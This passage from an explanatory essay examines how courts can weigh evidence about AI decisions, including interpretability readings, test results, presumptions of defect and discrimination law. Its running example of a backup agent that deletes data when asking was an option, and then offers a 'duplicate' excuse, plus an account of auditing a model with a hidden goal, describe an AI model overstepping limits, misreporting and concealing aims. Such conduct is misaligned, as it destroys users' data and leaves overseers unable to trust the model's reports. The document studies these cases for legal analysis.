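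The draft isn't law and may never be. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reported that panelists advising the committee on 15 October struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that officials were moving towards shelving the project by 3 November. Ontario is closer to having rules. Its proposal would make parties disclose the AI system behind their evidence, its training methods and the prompts, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026).

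Draft Rule 707 would probably not affect many of the disputes over AI decisions. When a refused applicant sues a lender, her score is part of what she is challenging, not evidence that she is a bad risk. Likewise, a log entry of 0.82 for "bag" can prove that the car classified the object as a bag without anyone relying on that classification being correct. But a machine-written description of a model's activations is one AI system's inference about another, so a party who offered it without an expert would probably have to satisfy the rule.

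### Applying the reliability factors

The table applies the *Daubert* factors to three kinds of evidence.

| Factor | Option log | Feature attribution | Reading of a model's internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Rerun the system on the stored inputs | Anyone can check the arithmetic, but no test can pick the right comparison | Change the state and see whether the output changes |
| Peer review | Common for planning methods, less so for a company's own software | Extensive | Growing, though developers publish much of the work themselves |
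| Error rate | Measurable for the recording | Undefined until someone fixes the comparison | Unknown for most methods |
| Standards | Little agreement on which options to log | None for choosing the comparison group | None that the field enforces |
| General acceptance | High, as a record of events | Wide use, frequent disagreement | Useful in research, untried in court |

An option log should be the easiest evidence to admit, because the expert mainly has to show that the software recorded events correctly. She would need further evidence to show that the car could have followed a path it rejected. Testimony that attributes 9 points of the bank applicant's shortfall to her debts is harder to admit, because the other side can ask the expert to repeat the calculation using a typical homeowner as the comparison, which reduces the 9 points to 3.

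Secrecy makes all of this harder. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (2026) points out that a court often can't tell which data a vendor used for testing, and that trade secrets can keep other scientists from reviewing the algorithm. An unstable error rate is also a serious weakness, and *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) identifies it as the main obstacle for watermarks, the hidden marks that identify AI-made content.

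Even peer review may not help a judge much with internal readings. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for them to be compared. A judge who had seen only one of the first two papers would have had little reason to doubt it.

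Small choices can also change the result. Suppose the backup agent has three options and scores asking at 0, deleting at 2 and waiting at 2. An expert patches two parts of the network in turn. Patching part A lowers the score for deleting to 0, and patching part B raises the score for asking to 1.

| | Deleting's lead over asking | Probability of asking |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 6% |
| Part A patched | 0 | 11% |
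| Part B patched | 1 | 16% |

Part A matters more if the expert measures the gap between the scores, but part B matters more if she measures the probability of asking, so she could pick whichever measure suits her client. A judge could reduce this risk by requiring her to choose the measure before running the test. Lan and colleagues also recommend trying the method on random models, where it ought to find nothing, and reporting the cases where it failed.

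A party might also use an internal reading to support what a model said about itself. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a philosophical paper, sets two conditions for this. Researchers must identify the internal state independently of the reports it is supposed to explain, and they must change that state without changing the prompt. The expert who suppressed the agent's "duplicate" features met the second condition, but she would fail the first if she had labelled those features by looking for something that matched the agent's excuse.

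Research on fingerprint examination suggests how to measure the error rate of a method that nobody can fully explain. In 2011 Bradford Ulery and colleagues gave 169 examiners pairs of prints whose sources the researchers knew. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons between prints from different fingers, and wrongly ruled one out in 7.5% of comparisons between prints from the same finger.

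Researchers could similarly test interpretability experts by planting known causes of behavior in models. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic hid a goal in the model that later recommended chocolate for soup, and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only query the model failed. Four teams are too few to establish an error rate, and the successful teams didn't rely only on readings of the model's internals. A few hundred trials like this, including some on models with nothing hidden in them, would give a judge an error rate to use.

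### Test results

Courts already accept test results for some software instead of examining how it works inside. TrueAllele is a program that estimates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) found 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over access to its source code. The courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. In a 2015 California case, the court thought published descriptions of the method, expert testimony and validation studies were enough. But a New Jersey court ordered disclosure in 2021, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven validation studies.

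The New Jersey defendant could point to a problem in a similar program, FST. Its code left out stretches of DNA that carried little information, which made guilt look more likely than it was. This choice wasn't visible in the program's documentation, and experts could read the code only because a court had ordered its release in an earlier case. Cen and colleagues call this a Catch-22, because defendants may need the code to show why they need it.

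They suggest that one kind of access can often replace another. A claimant who can't see a model's weights might learn about as much with its logs, permission to query it and enough computing power. They also propose that the court start from what the claimant has to prove. Running the system may be enough for a defective-design claim, but it may not be if she has to show how the system used a fact about her.

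Test results are strongest as evidence of general safety, but rare harms require a huge amount of testing. If a fleet of cars causes *r* deaths per mile on average, the chance that it drives *m* miles without a death is $e^{-rm}$. For this to be below 5%, *m* must be at least

$$m = \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3.0}{r}$$

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. They used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Companies therefore also run scenario tests, staging dangerous situations on a track or in a simulator. These tests produce many near-collisions quickly, but only of the kinds that testers thought to stage.

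Even excellent overall safety figures don't establish what happened in a particular crash. Suppose a self-driving fleet has a fifth as many crashes as human drivers, all caused by faults an engineer could have fixed in a week. The fleet is much safer than human drivers, but each injured person may still have a good claim for defective design. An average can also hide a high error rate in one group. If a system is wrong for 1% of people in one group and 11% in the other, and the second group is a tenth of the population, the overall error rate is only 2%.

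The Wisconsin Supreme Court faced this problem in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis after seeing a score from COMPAS, a secret program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The court allowed this because Loomis could check the information about him and challenge the score, and because studies had found the program reasonably accurate. None of those studies had covered Wisconsin's population, so the court required a written warning with future scores. The warning cautions judges but doesn't help a defendant show that his own score is wrong.

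### Defending the outcome

A court could instead require the lender to defend its refusal, whatever the model did. Górski argues for this with a distinction from the philosophy of science between the *context of discovery*, how someone arrives at a conclusion, and the *context of justification*, how they support it. The chemist August Kekulé said the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accepted the structure because of the evidence, without needing to investigate the daydream. An appeal court likewise usually reviews a judge's written reasons, not everything that went through her mind.

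The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield made a similar case in 2021. She argued that people are owed a justification from someone accountable, who can show that the decision fits the rules, more than an explanation of how the system works.

A justification can show that the rules permit an outcome. That is enough when, for example, an employer has to prove that a hiring test is necessary to its business, but not when the actual reason matters, as it does when a court has to decide whether the stated reason is a pretext. The lender with the postcode model could write an excellent justification for refusing the applicant based on her $18,000 of debts. But lenders have a lot of discretion, so it could probably have justified lending to her as well, which makes its justification a poor check on either decision.

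A regulator can make the justification more useful by checking it against the lender's other decisions. Suppose the lender says debts above $15,000 are too risky, but its records show that it approved 300 of the 1,000 applicants who owed more than that. Either it has a different rule or it makes exceptions. If it replies that those 300 had high incomes, the regulator can check their incomes too. The regulator needs the lender's records for this, but not its model.

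### Contesting the decision

Freiesleben and colleagues start with a person who believes a decision is wrong and define the ways it could be wrong. Let *y* be 1 if a loan applicant would repay and 0 if she wouldn't. Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that someone with her characteristics *x* repays, and let *τ* be the lender's threshold. The lender knows *τ* but not *y*, *p* or *x*. Instead of *p* and *x*, it has a model's estimate $\hat p$ and the data in its files, $\tilde x$, which may contain errors.

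| Decision | Approve if |
|---|---|
| Correct given what actually happens | *y* = 1 |
| Correct given her true characteristics | *p*(*x*) > *τ* |
| The lender's actual decision | $\hat p(\tilde x)$ > *τ* |

The lender estimated a 62% chance that the applicant would repay and refused her because its threshold is 70%. If 75% of people with her characteristics repay, the refusal was a mistake by the lender's own standard, even if she is one of the 25% who wouldn't have repaid. Errors in her file are evidence of such a mistake, as is disagreement between equally good models. If she can show that she will certainly repay, she has a stronger argument, because the probabilities no longer matter.

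Freiesleben and colleagues rely on the lender's own standards because they expect most disputes to end in negotiation rather than court. A lender that wants to lend to people who repay has a reason to correct its mistakes about them. But the applicant can't use this approach to argue that the threshold is too high or that lenders shouldn't consider postcodes. If people in her area repay less often, refusing her because of her postcode could be correct by the lender's standard and still be illegal.

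This kind of check also requires people to challenge decisions, and explanations may discourage them from doing so. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group was told how the AI worked, another was told how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation. According to UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, both explanations raised trust. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal was 5.26 among people who received no explanation, 4.46 among those told how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those told how it reached the recommendation.

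These results don't show that the explanations were true. Participants couldn't check them, and no group received a false explanation for comparison, so the study couldn't show whether people trust true explanations more. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust, and a courteous false explanation might produce the same feeling. Explaining how the AI worked also discouraged appeals nearly as much as explaining the recommendation itself. A court that gave people plausible but false explanations might therefore receive fewer appeals and correct fewer of its mistakes, so a regulator shouldn't treat a fall in appeals as a sign that decisions have improved.

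### Changing who has to prove what

A court can also decide a case without an explanation if the law determines who loses when there isn't one. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a Liverpool warehouse onto a man in the street. He couldn't say what had gone wrong inside, but barrels don't usually fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless. The court held that the accident was itself evidence of negligence and left it to the flour dealer to show otherwise.

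The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, does something similar for software, including AI. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Products already on the market remain under the 1985 directive, though a substantial later update can bring an old product under the new rules. An injured person must still prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but the court can help. For a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, the rules work like this:

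1. If he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
2. The court presumes that the car was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, if the car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
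3. Once he has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect.
4. Sometimes technical complexity makes a defect or its causal role excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure. If he shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court then presumes it. The directive's preamble gives the example of a causal link that he could prove only by explaining an AI system's inner workings.

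The manufacturer can rebut each presumption, but it will often need an explanation of its own to do so, which gives it a reason to build cars that keep good records. The duty to disclose covers only evidence the manufacturer has. If the car never stored the paths it rejected, the manufacturer isn't withholding them, and the pedestrian would have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty. He would still need evidence that a defect was likely, such as the speed log or a rerun of the planner.

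The main objection to presuming that a product defect caused the harm is that some manufacturers will have to pay when none did. Courts also misjudge the cause under the ordinary rules, but the injured person then more often bears the loss. A regulator also can't learn from a presumption which part of the car needs fixing.

The directive doesn't cover most of the other disputes. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data they don't use for work at all. The company that lost its backup can't claim because it isn't an individual, and the refused applicant can't because purely financial loss and discrimination don't count by themselves. The European Commission had proposed a second directive with similar presumptions for claims based on fault,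 but withdrew it in 2025.

The applicant may do better under discrimination law. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer's staff couldn't tell why they earned what they did, and women earned less on average. The Court of Justice held that the employer had to prove that its pay system wasn't discriminatory. Under the EU's race equality directive of 2000, the burden of proof also shifts once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination. An applicant could perhaps do this with approval rates for each ethnic group, without knowing anything about the model, but those rates are hard to get. In *Meister* (2012), the Court held that a rejected job applicant had no right to information about the person the company hired, but that a refusal to disclose anything could count as evidence of discrimination.

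### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the injured person doesn't have to prove fault. The Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability but still requires proof of a defect, unless one is presumed. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 goes further by not requiring proof of a defect. If an insured automated car at least partly causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim.

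The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Any dispute over why the car braked late is between two companies that can afford engineers, and the pedestrian doesn't have to wait for the result. But if neither insurers nor regulators investigate, the cause may never be found.

Strict liability suits collisions because an injury is a loss whatever caused it, but most loan refusals are lawful and many are sensible. A lender that had to compensate everyone it refused would stop lending or approve people who couldn't repay. Someone therefore has to separate wrongful refusals from the rest, which again requires finding out why the lender refused.

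### Banning opaque systems

A court or legislature can also prohibit opaque systems for some decisions. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), which Górski cites, the Court of Justice considered an EU law on screening airline passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime. It held that authorities couldn't use self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review, partly because a passenger might not be able to challenge a result effectively in court if nobody could tell why the program had flagged her.

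How much harm a ban on opaque systems does depends on the alternatives. For many credit decisions, a lender can use a model that people can read and lose little accuracy. For reading medical scans or recognising a pedestrian in the dark, there may be no readable model that works nearly as well. If an opaque system finds more tumours than radiologists do, banning it spares patients unexplained diagnoses, but some cancers it would have found will be missed.

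Legislators also have to define opacity. A ban on learned systems would still allow a hand-written program with millions of possible paths from input to decision, which a judge couldn't follow either. It would also prohibit a three-line scoring rule if a training program had chosen the numbers.
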